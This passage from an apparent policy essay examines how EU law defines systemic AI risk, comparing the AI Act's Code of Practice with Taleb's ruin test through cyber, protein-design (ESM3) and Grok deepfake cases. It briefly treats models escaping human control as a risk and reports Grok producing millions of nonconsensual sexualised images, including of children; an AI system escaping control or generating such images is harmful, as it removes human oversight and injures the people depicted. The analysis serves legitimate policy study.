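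Competition puts the most pressure on them. Some companies' frameworks contain a "marginal risk" clause, which would let them release a riskier model if rivals have already released comparably unsafe ones. The German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that this was allowed only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Similarly, the Code does not require a provider to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

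Marginal reasoning makes sense for some harms but not others. If a free model already gives useful instructions for making a poison, a second one adds little risk. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, every new model adds another chance of escape. If ten models each have an independent 0.1% risk of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1%. No developer can reduce that risk by pointing to the other nine models, and under the ruin test, the risks rivals take never justify adding more.

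Providers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Code lists keeping the parameters private at first as a possible safeguard but does not require it. For a potentially ruinous harm, the decision to publish would matter most, because every later remedy depends on it.

### Cyber offence under both tests

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The Code already treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, so the provider does not have to argue that it is one. The provider writes a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model to find a flaw in remote-maintenance software used by hospitals and water companies, and then to build a worm, a program that copies itself between computers.

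The provider tests whether the model can find unknown flaws and break into a simulated company network. It might also compare what novices can do with and without the model's help. Suppose its framework has three tiers: helping with known attacks, finding new flaws in common software, and carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help. The model reaches the second tier, for which the framework requires the provider to block suspicious requests and offer the most capable version only to security firms. If testers cannot bypass these safeguards, and the provider has left a margin for abilities the tests missed, it can find the risk acceptable and release the model.

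The first case for the ruin test is the worm, which spreads by contagion from each infected computer to others. If each infected computer would infect three more when nobody intervened, the worm would keep spreading until it ran out of vulnerable computers. But if the owners of three quarters of those computers install a patch, each infection causes only 0.75 more on average, and the outbreak dies out after about four infections in total for each initial one. The losses are probably fat-tailed, since one successful worm could do more damage than thousands of ordinary break-ins.

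But recovery is usually possible. Technicians can clean the computers and restore files from backups. Some losses would be permanent, such as the death of a patient or the exposure of medical records, but society would survive them. On this reading, the worm is like the 2008 crash, systemic and fat-tailed but not ruinous. Officials and companies could weigh the harm against the model's benefits, including its help in finding security flaws before criminals do. The Code is the more demanding test here, because it requires a full assessment of a risk that Taleb and colleagues would leave to ordinary risk management.

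The result changes if attackers could destroy power grid equipment on several continents faster than factories could replace it, and societies could not recover. The ruin test would then forbid the release unless the provider could show that such an attack was impossible or would stay local. Testing the model could not show this, because it depends on how the grids connect and how many spare parts exist. Under the Code, the scenario would raise the estimated severity, but the provider could still multiply it by a small probability and proceed.

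Governments can also make the system less fragile without changing the model. The European Commission (2026) cites the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of hardware and software to design their products securely by the end of 2027, and separate rules for energy, transport and finance. Such measures reduce how many computers a worm can reach, whichever model wrote it.

The other specified risks differ in how well they fit the ruin-based definition. The Code puts contagious pathogens and chemical weapons under one heading, although only the pathogens spread by themselves. Loss of control is close to irreversible by definition, at least if nobody can shut the model down later, but it is ruinous only if the model can also do vast damage. Manipulation could reach millions of people, but they can change their minds and governments can rerun a corrupted election, so it could be ruinous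 only if it destroys a society's ability to correct itself.

### The dispute over scope

The narrow list of specified risks was a compromise. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during drafting over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers, including existential ones, or give equal attention to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. The latter harms may be more likely to occur now and affect many vulnerable people, but including them would have made providers' costs less predictable. The final text includes fundamental rights among its five broad types of risk, but the specified list mentions them only as something that manipulation could undermine.

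A provider must always assess its model for cyber offence, but it must assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if it first concludes that the risk qualifies. If the risk qualifies, the provider may use other acceptance criteria where capability tiers are unsuitable. Hacker and colleagues call the lack of mandatory assessment a significant gap, and they doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks that are assessed only if a provider decides they qualify.

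Academic researchers use the term much more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 categories of systemic risk, drawn from 86 documents selected from an initial 1,781. About five roughly match the Code's four: control, warfare, security, democracy and information. The other eight are discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, the concentration of power, and irreversible change, which covers lasting damage to social structures, culture and human relationships. Irreversibility is a separate kind of harm in the taxonomy, an optional characteristic in the Code and a necessary condition in the ruin test.

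The taxonomy shows what researchers write about, which is weaker evidence of what providers should assess. Uuk and colleagues deliberately did not judge how plausible any of the risks were. Their search terms included "societal impact" as well as "existential risk", so a broad result was likely from the start. They also read the Act's definition as covering large-scale threats to society in general, without examining whether each risk is specific to the most advanced models. (The taxonomy and the article by Hacker and colleagues share an author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, so they are not entirely independent support for a wider list.)

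The legal argument turns on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities:

- A whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism.
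- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it. Producing text would be enough, so false output and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading is correct. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and Recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capability. The third reading fits badly with the Commission's guidelines and with the Code's listed capabilities, which are mostly more specific abilities such as offensive hacking.

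Suppose an older model creates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs €5 billion, and a new model raises that chance to one in a hundred. The expected damage rises from €5 million to €50 million a year, so on the second reading the risk is specific to the new model. Now suppose employers use both models for hiring, and each unfairly rejects 20,000 people a year. That harm is certain and large, but the new model doesn't increase it, so it isn't systemic in law.

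The second reading can miss gradual change. If each of five generations of models raises a risk by 20%, no single increase may look significant, but the risk ends up about two and a half times as high as at the start. The result therefore depends heavily on how old a model regulators choose for the comparison. The ruin test avoids this problem because it is based on absolute danger, so a ruinous risk is intolerable even if last year's model also carried it.

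The Commission has since described the risks more broadly than the Code's list does. In announcing enforcement at the end of July 2026, it named the four specified risks and added "threats to fundamental rights", according to The Brussels Times. The same wording appears in a 3 August version of the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An announcement cannot add a fifth specified risk to the Code, and the Commission introduced all five only as examples. Still, a provider that leaves fundamental rights out of its assessment can expect the AI Office to question the omission.

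### The case for a narrow list

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they argue that risks specific to frontier capabilities are the core of the legal definition, and ask the Commission to state that the duties apply only to those risks. The procedure involves expert testing, outside evaluators and frequent reports for each risk. If providers had to apply it to every social harm a model might contribute to, they would have less time for the dangers that only they can test for.

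The AI Office faces a similar constraint. Touzet, an advocate of early and active enforcement, told Tech Policy Press that only about 35 people there work on enforcement. The drafters had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit alone. Given the small team, Touzet said it should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested it might start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning.

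Another reason is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Testers can check whether a model finds a software flaw or helps a novice with a laboratory procedure, and a provider can base tiers on the results. Discrimination is much harder to tie to a level of capability, since a weak model may discriminate more than a strong one. Other laws also cover many of the missing harms, including discrimination by hiring tools.

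However, those laws mostly regulate the firms that use or sell the finished product, and those firms may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the underlying model. This is a good argument for giving the model's provider some duty to look for such bias, though not necessarily the same duty as for biological weapons. The drafters' choice is a reasonable way for a small regulator to set priorities. But the fact that older models also cause a large, well-documented harm would be a poor reason to let a provider ignore it.

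Adding risks to the list would not bring more models under the Code. A model that designs proteins could contribute to a biological danger, but if it isn't a general-purpose model, its provider has no duty to assess even the four specified risks.

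## ESM3, a protein model: high stakes outside the general-purpose category

Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must always assess certain risks, including biological weapons. But a model can be highly capable in biology without being general-purpose. The company EvolutionaryScale released one such model, ESM3, in June 2024. It designs proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, but cannot write an email or hold a conversation.

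### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. During training, ESM3 learned to fill in hidden parts of the proteins' sequence, structure and function. A scientist using the model also gives it partial information, such as a few amino acids to keep and a keyword for the function, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

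The team tested it on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They gave ESM3 a few essential parts of a natural version, generated tens of thousands of candidates and made 88 of them in the laboratory. One was very different from any known fluorescent protein, but fifty times dimmer than the natural ones. The team used it as the starting point for a second batch. The best protein from that batch was about as bright as natural ones, although it shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative. Hayes and colleagues estimate that evolution would need more than 500 million years to produce that much difference, extrapolating from six species of corals and their relatives.

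The paper appeared in *Science* in 2025 under the same title. Its supplement, Hayes (2025), gives the training compute for each size:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Through the company's servers |
| 7 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | Through the company's servers |
| 1.4 billion (open version) | About 2.7 × 10^21 | Free to download |

The formula for language models gives nearly the same result for the largest version, about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 98.5 billion parameters × 1.8 trillion tokens). This is just over a tenth of the compute threshold, so the Act does not presume that ESM3 has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if they are general-purpose.

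### Whether a protein model can be general

ESM3 clearly meets one of the conditions in Article 3(63), suitability for many downstream systems. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* describes the ESM series as a foundation for many applications. For example, EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that two companies adapted an earlier ESM model to look for dangerous variants of the COVID-19 virus, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

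The other two conditions, significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, are harder to apply. For these, the Commission's guidelines give a rough criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP and an output of language, images or video. (The draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.) Only the largest ESM3 meets the compute requirement, and no version meets the output requirement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the guidelines also exclude specialised models above the compute threshold, such as those for weather forecasting or games.

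Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues object to this result in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a conference paper from May 2026. They accept that ESM3 is outside the class under the Commission's current reading of the law, but argue that it should be included because it could help people develop biological weapons. They blame the guidelines for tying generality to human language, and the Act for not defining generality.

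The preamble gives them some support. Recital 97 only repeats that a general-purpose model must be general and able to do many tasks. But Recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, "should be considered to display significant generality". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, as ESM3 did. Read literally, the recital covers even the smallest version of ESM3.

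But the same reading would cover a billion-parameter weather model trained this way, and few people would call that general-purpose. Recital 98 also treats parameter count as only one possible sign of generality, and Recital 99's typical examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. A recital cannot remove the article's requirement of distinct tasks. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, find a sequence that fits a given structure, label a protein's functions and invent new proteins. A biologist may consider these tasks as different as diagnosing an illness and developing a drug for it, while a lawyer thinking of ChatGPT would class them all as protein work.

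A measure of general ability would probably put ESM3 outside the category too. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Burden and colleagues that assesses generality by four groups of abilities, including comprehension and expression, and quantitative and logical reasoning. ESM3 has no obvious way to show most of these abilities outside biology.

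The European Commission could treat a protein model as general-purpose without breaking its own guidelines, but nothing in them suggests that it intends to. It calls its criterion "not an absolute rule", promises to assess models case by case and accepts that a model trained with less compute may still be general-purpose. But it doesn't mention models that produce no language or images. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the Commission justifies its choice of outputs in the guidelines by claiming that no others give a model such a wide range of capabilities.

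### The argument from Annex XIII

If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission would assess it against the designation criteria in Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues think it meets at least two of them. The annex lists biological sequences among its examples of input and output. They also consider ESM3 to be at the frontier of protein design.

The annex's example of biological sequences shows that the legislators had biology in mind, but not that they considered specialised biological models general-purpose. A language model that can also read genetic sequences would fit the annex just as well. The annex only helps to choose among models that already meet Article 3(63), so it can't be used to determine whether ESM3 does.

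The claim about the frontier is right for some tasks and doubtful for others. Hayes reports that the largest ESM3 scored 0.88 on one standard set of structure predictions, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.72 on a harder one. AlphaFold 2, an older model built specifically to predict structures, scored 0.90 and 0.86. Even if ESM3 were the best at every protein task, the legal standard is the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act does not make clear whether being far ahead in one field is enough.

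Qureshi and colleagues also weaken their case with an error about compute. They attribute the largest version's 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest, and conclude that even the smallest exceeds the Commission's 10^23 criterion tenfold. It used less than 3% of the criterion. They concentrate on this version because it is open, so a malicious user could copy it most easily, but it is also the furthest from the criterion. The largest version meets the compute part of the criterion, but its provider controls access to it.

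### A harm that reproduces itself

Infectious disease is the clearest case for the ruin test, since each infection can cause others. In January 2020 Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb published a short note on the new coronavirus that applied the test to it. They argued that global travel had made epidemics fat-tailed, and that governments should reduce travel and contact immediately instead of waiting for better data. Humanity would very probably survive any single outbreak, they thought, but would not survive an endless series of them. (This is the argument from repeated exposure, with the same limit.)

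The note also treats uncertainty about the virus as a reason for more caution. If each case leads to 2.5 more, one initial case produces about 9,500 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If the true number is equally likely to be 2 or 3, the average is still 2.5, but the expected number of new cases in that round rises to about 30,000, because faster spread adds far more cases than slower spread removes.

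The note is about a virus, not AI, so applying it to ESM3 is an extrapolation. Most of what ESM3 designs could not spread like a virus, because proteins do not copy themselves. A poisonous designed enzyme would harm the people exposed to it, but they would not pass it on. Contagion becomes possible only when a protein is part of something that reproduces, such as a virus or an engineered plant. Even then, an epidemic is ruin only if society can't recover from it.

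Taleb and colleagues wrote their test for things that spread after release, such as modified crops. ESM3 is a tool that someone might use to make such a thing, as are microscopes and textbooks. Much of biology, including vaccine research, would have to stop if toolmakers had to prove safety with near-certainty whenever a tool slightly increased the chance of a ruinous pandemic. Taleb and colleagues exempt risks whose probability is practically zero, so whether their test covers ESM3 depends on how much the model adds to the chance of such a pandemic.

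### How much the model adds

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to complete every step, so the gains multiply. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 75% for four steps would increase this to about 4%, roughly five times as high.

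But the overall probability still depends heavily on the steps the model does not help with. If the attacker had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of obtaining the materials, the overall probability would still rise fivefold, but from a much smaller base, from about 0.0016% to 0.008%. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that they combine materials, laboratory access and the danger of being caught into a single step, although these remain serious obstacles. Their ratings are subjective, and no experiment has tested them.

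Other researchers disagree about the size of the risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite two papers from 2025. Peppin and others found that biological models are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and noted that there are few robust ways to measure that risk. Brent and McKelvey argued that current AI raises the risk of biological weapons, but they studied general language models, so their work is only indirect evidence about ESM3.

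The fluorescent protein shows that such models are powerful but depend on laboratories. ESM3 found a working design among proteins no one had explored, but expert biologists had to select, make and measure its suggestions in two rounds before they had a bright one. Making one harmless glowing protein is also much simpler than making a virus that survives and spreads.

Model size makes a large difference. Hayes and colleagues gave three sizes of ESM3 extra training on good and bad examples, then tested them on 46 difficult design tasks. The largest solved 65.5% and the smallest 18.8%, as judged by another computer model. Results for the best version are therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

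EvolutionaryScale also weakened the open version on purpose. Before training, the company removed 10.6 million sequences related to viruses or to agents on an American government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also took out 14% of the function keywords. Hayes and colleagues then compared the result with a similar model trained without these precautions. They measured how well each model's predictions of the effects of mutations agreed with laboratory data, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

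| Proteins tested | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Other | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The filter reduced the ability most relevant to viruses by about 40% and barely affected the model's other abilities. The score for predicting the structures of viral proteins fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. These computer tests do not measure whether someone could use ESM3 to make something dangerous that they could not have made without it.

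Before releasing the open version, the company asked outside experts to review it, and they unanimously agreed that its benefits greatly outweighed its risks. That seems reasonable for a small, filtered model, but it is a judgement that weighs benefits against risks. Under the ruin test, the company would have had to show that the model could not contribute to a pandemic, or that any outbreak would stay local.

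### Dangerous without being general

The evidence does not show that ESM3 threatens ruin, but its legal position would be the same if it did. Under the Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class only if it first finds the model general, and generality is separate from the capacity for ruin. A language model that accountants use to sort invoices is general but far from ruinous. A future model that could reliably design a pandemic virus might be useless for anything else, and so fall outside the class.

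The legislators had good reason to start with generality, because rules for particular uses miss much of what a general model can do. The uses of a specialised model are easier to foresee, so lawmakers can write separate rules for them. But those rules have to exist, and Qureshi and colleagues found that the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses do not list biological AI models.

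Their quickest remedy is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly and then designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. They would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well, perhaps by accepting models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. A court might not accept so broad a reading, and the reading could also impose paperwork on harmless specialised models for weather or chemistry. They also suggest adding biological models to the export controls, but this would do little about misuse inside the Union.

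Another of their proposals fits the problem better, although it would take longer. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model for its dangerous capabilities even if it is not general-purpose. Officials would then have to show how a particular model adds to the danger, and the present evidence on ESM3 would probably not be enough.

No remedy can recall copies of the open version that people have already downloaded. The rules would matter more for a stronger successor, if they required its provider to assess the biological risk before deciding whether to publish it.

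## Grok's sexualised images on X: widespread harm that is not ruin

The danger from a protein model is still hypothetical, but an image tool on the social network X harmed a great many people within days. The tool is part of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into X. At the turn of 2026, a short instruction was enough for X users to make Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses.

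### The images and the investigation

The surge began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. In nine days, Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or about 140 a minute. The Decoder attributes this figure to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The Greek newspaper *Ta Nea* (2026) reports that the group's own estimate, which also includes men and children, is about 3 million images in less than two weeks, of which 23,000 appeared to show children. Both figures are outside estimates and count images rather than people, so the number of victims is unknown.

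A sexualised image can harm the person in it even if nobody believes it is real. Colleagues, classmates and strangers can see it, and the person cannot find out who has kept a copy. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. A Commission official told reporters these measures did not settle the wider concerns. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

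On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's statement, quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and may not have sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing features that would greatly change those risks. The Commission can order interim measures, accept commitments from X or find that X broke the law.

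The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published preliminary findings. By then it had fined three companies under the DSA, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. X was one of them, but its €120 million fine came before the Grok images and concerned other matters, including misleading verification badges. The changes the Commission accepted from X in July 2026 also relate to that earlier case, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, reported in October that it was moving on to decide whether X had complied with British law.

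### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The DSA has no definition of systemic risk. It attaches duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, about a tenth of its population, and lists the harms they must assess. Hacker and colleagues group these into four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
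- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

X has about 112 million monthly users in the EU, far above the limit, and the Grok images fit at least three of the categories. X's duties under the DSA do not depend on how advanced its technology is, so they would be the same if Grok were a mediocre model. The DSA also does not require an effect on the Union market. Partly for these reasons, Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

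The DSA's approach also has weaknesses. A platform with 44 million users could offer the same tool without having to assess systemic risks, although each image would hurt its victim just as much. The DSA's open-ended list of risks also leaves regulators and companies to argue about when a harm is systemic and which parts of a service an assessment must cover.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA covers a platform's service and its "related systems", and Vergnolle argues that Grok counts as one or the other in all three forms available to X users. If she is right, X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet ruled on this, and its decision would also clarify whether other platforms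 can leave their chatbots out of their risk assessments.

### Systemic risk under the AI Act

xAI signed the Code of Practice chapter for providers of models with systemic risk, so it presumably expects the stricter duties to apply to at least some of its models. But a model can be in that class without every harm it causes counting as a systemic risk. Sexualised images are not among the Code's four specified risks, so xAI would have to assess them as systemic only if it concluded that they met the legal definition.

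The harm from Grok's sexualised images is probably not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues think a harm is "specific" only if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe than other models do. They give apps that undress people in photographs as an example of severe harm from image models that are not at the frontier. These apps first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews (2026), and people have downloaded them more than 705 million times. Many downloads may come from the same users, so this is not a count of abusers.

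xAI's model may have produced more convincing pictures than the older apps, but Grok's position on X probably mattered more. Users did not have to find a disreputable app, install it and then post the result somewhere else. They could ask for an image on a network they already used, and Grok would publish it there. A weaker image model in the same position might have done nearly as much damage.

The Grok images also fit poorly with the definition's requirement of propagation "across the value chain", because they spread mainly from user to user. Hacker and colleagues point out that the AI Act addresses risks that spread vertically, from a model into the products that other firms build on it, whereas the DSA addresses risks that spread horizontally, between users.

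The legislators expected the AI Act and the DSA to overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that officials should presume that the provider of a model built into a very large platform has met the Act's corresponding duties, because the platform already manages risk under the DSA. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this can work only if the platform examines how the model and the platform increase each other's risks. X's reports did not examine Grok, so under this presumption officials would have treated Grok's risks as assessed when nobody had assessed them.

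### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose a broader account of systemic risk to cover such gaps. They derive four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the harm, whether it is collective, whether it may be irreversible, and whether the system is so complex that failures can cascade unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which a systemic risk can arise:

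- **One model:** many services depend on the same model and share its flaws.
- **Several models:** different models fail together, for example because their developers used similar training data.
- **A model and a platform:** a large platform spreads or reinforces a model's harmful output.
- **A model and an institution:** a police force, a government or a financial firm builds a model into its decisions. Software that predicts crime from biased records, for example, may keep sending officers to the same districts.

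They call Grok on X "a nearly perfect example" of the third level. They do not apply their four criteria to the case one by one, but it appears to meet all of them to some degree. Three million images is a large scale. The harm is collective if women who have never been targeted stop posting photographs or avoid public debate because they might be next, a loss that a count of the images would not include. It is irreversible for a victim whose picture strangers have saved. The outcome depended on how the model, the platform and its users interacted, so testing the model alone in a laboratory would not have predicted it.

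The criteria describe the case better than the AI Act's definition does, and they can cover a harm that an older model can also cause. But they are easy to satisfy. A newspaper that publishes private photographs of celebrities for years also harms many people, may discourage others from public life and cannot take the pictures back. A regulator who used the criteria to assign legal duties would need to decide how large, collective and irreversible a harm has to be.

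### The ruin test applied to Grok

Grok's sexualised images clearly would not count as ruin if we extended the ruin test to them, which Taleb and colleagues have not done. The images may do lasting harm to many victims, but they did not threaten the survival of society or of any system on which everyone depends.

There was probably some contagion. Each public image showed other users what Grok would do, and some of them may have copied the request. But unlike the spread of a virus, this copying depended on a single tool, and X could stop it by switching that tool off.

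The losses are thin-tailed if we count them by victim, because no one person's suffering makes up much of the total. They may be fat-tailed if we count by incident, since nine days on X could cause more harm than thousands of cases of someone misusing a small app. Even after the worst incident, society could still repair its laws and software, so the precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues would not apply.

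Because these images do not threaten ruin, the ruin test would leave the decision on a ban to cost-benefit analysis, which is an odd way to judge sexual images of children. No regulator would weigh the users' enjoyment against the children's suffering, and the images would be no more acceptable if the enjoyment were greater. Criminal law already prohibits many acts because of what they do to the victim, even though those acts could never destroy a society. The danger of ruin is therefore one reason for a ban, but a government that finds no such danger may still have another.

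### A ban on making the images

The EU's legislators amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate two kinds of material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The first is realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to that particular use of AI. The second is child sexual abuse material, which is banned regardless of consent.

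The ban that negotiators agreed on in May covered systems that companies sell for this purpose, systems that they sell without reasonable measures to prevent it, and deployers who use a system to make such material (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

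The rule about safeguards makes this ban wider than an ordinary ban on a particular use. Providers can usually keep a hiring tool out of the high-risk tier by genuinely offering it for something else, but advertising an image editor for holiday photographs does not exempt its provider from this ban, because the editor must also have safeguards against misuse. The provider does not have to stop every attempt. If users asked for 3 million prohibited images and a filter blocked 99.9% of the requests, 3,000 would still get through, and regulators would have to decide whether the filter was reasonable. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

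National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. The DSA applies to Grok as part of X but not to a separate app outside its scope, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*. The ban applies to such an app directly, and the Commission can use the DSA to press the large stores that distribute it.

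Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. Her argument is strong for X, since the DSA already required the company to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. It is weaker for small apps not run by very large platforms. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap in the law on deepfakes and used the Omnibus to fill it.

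### Whether local harms can add up to ruin

The main challenge to the verdict that this harm is not ruin comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Hacker's co-authors. Writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers, usually imagine one overwhelming event. Toby Ord, for example, describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and also presents an accumulative hypothesis, that many smaller harms from AI could together lead to the same end.

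The mechanism has three stages. First, harms such as manipulation, false information, surveillance and cyberattacks weaken democratic institutions, markets and people's trust in one another. These kinds of damage then interact. For example, a public that no longer trusts its government may ignore its advice in an economic crisis. Finally, a shock that a healthier society would have survived, perhaps quite a modest one, sets off failures that spread from one weakened system to the next until recovery is impossible.

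The hypothesis requires that damage outpace repair for a long time, not merely that AI do a lot of damage. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units. AI harms lower that limit by 3 units a year, and repairs such as new laws and better security restore 2. After 40 years the limit is 60, and a shock of 70, which the society could once have survived, destroys it. If repairs restored 3 units a year, the limit would stay at 100 and the society would always survive that shock.

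The Grok images could contribute to the kind of risk Kasirzadeh describes, though Kasirzadeh did not write about them. If women leave politics to avoid this kind of abuse, voters lose representatives. If people stop trusting photographs, a guilty official can dismiss a real one as fake. Neither effect is close to ruin, but officials applying the ruin test could miss them if they always examined one incident at a time. Taleb and colleagues should take this possibility seriously, since in their account of the 2008 crash the danger built up slowly.

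Almost anything can weaken a society a little. Biased hiring tools reduce trust in employers, spam reduces trust in email, and tabloids and tax evasion do damage without any AI. If a small contribution to a possible collapse were enough for the ruin test, developers of products such as hiring tools would have to prove with near-certainty that their products were safe. The test would then no longer separate engineered crops from office software, which is the kind of distinction Taleb and colleagues designed it to make. Kasirzadeh does not say how much accumulated harm is too much. She suggests that experts could set critical thresholds using risk assessments, past trends and regular monitoring, but leaves the values to later work.

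Governments can treat total carbon emissions as a possible source of ruin while regulating cars by ordinary means, because total emissions may threaten the planet even though one car journey does not. Officials could similarly watch for signs that institutions are losing their ability to recover, without classifying each harmful product as ruinous. This is much harder than measuring carbon dioxide, because trust and resilience have no agreed unit.

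The Grok case gives some evidence of how quickly harm can be repaired. X restricted the feature about a week after the surge began, and the EU had a ban in force within a year. But more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had not decided whether X broke the law. If regulators regularly take longer to deal with one kind of abuse than companies take to release a tool that enables the next, the damage could build up in the way Kasirzadeh fears.

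## Company, model or use: whether a general-purpose technology can be classed as a whole

The EU's ban on AI that undresses people covers one use of image models and leaves the rest legal, including restoring old photographs and drawing a storyboard for a film. Legislators could ban the harmful use alone because they could describe it and require companies to block it. Regulators face a harder choice when a technology has countless uses, one of which might cause ruin, and nobody can be sure of blocking that one alone. They could then judge the use, the model, the company that develops it or the whole technology.

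### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). Such a technology spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and makes it worthwhile for other industries to invent things of their own. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Once small electric motors were cheap, for instance, factory owners no longer had to line up their machines along a long shaft driven by a steam engine and could rebuild the factory to suit the work.

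"General-purpose technology" is a broader category than the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model" because it covers every version of a technology, including those nobody has built yet, rather than a single product.

Under this definition, most uses of a general-purpose technology come later, from people other than its inventors, so a regulator can't list them at the start. The benefits are spread over many industries and the inventors collect only part of them, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg worried that inventors would invest too little. Restricting the technology at the source has a similar effect, because it holds back every industry that would have built on it.

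### Classing by use

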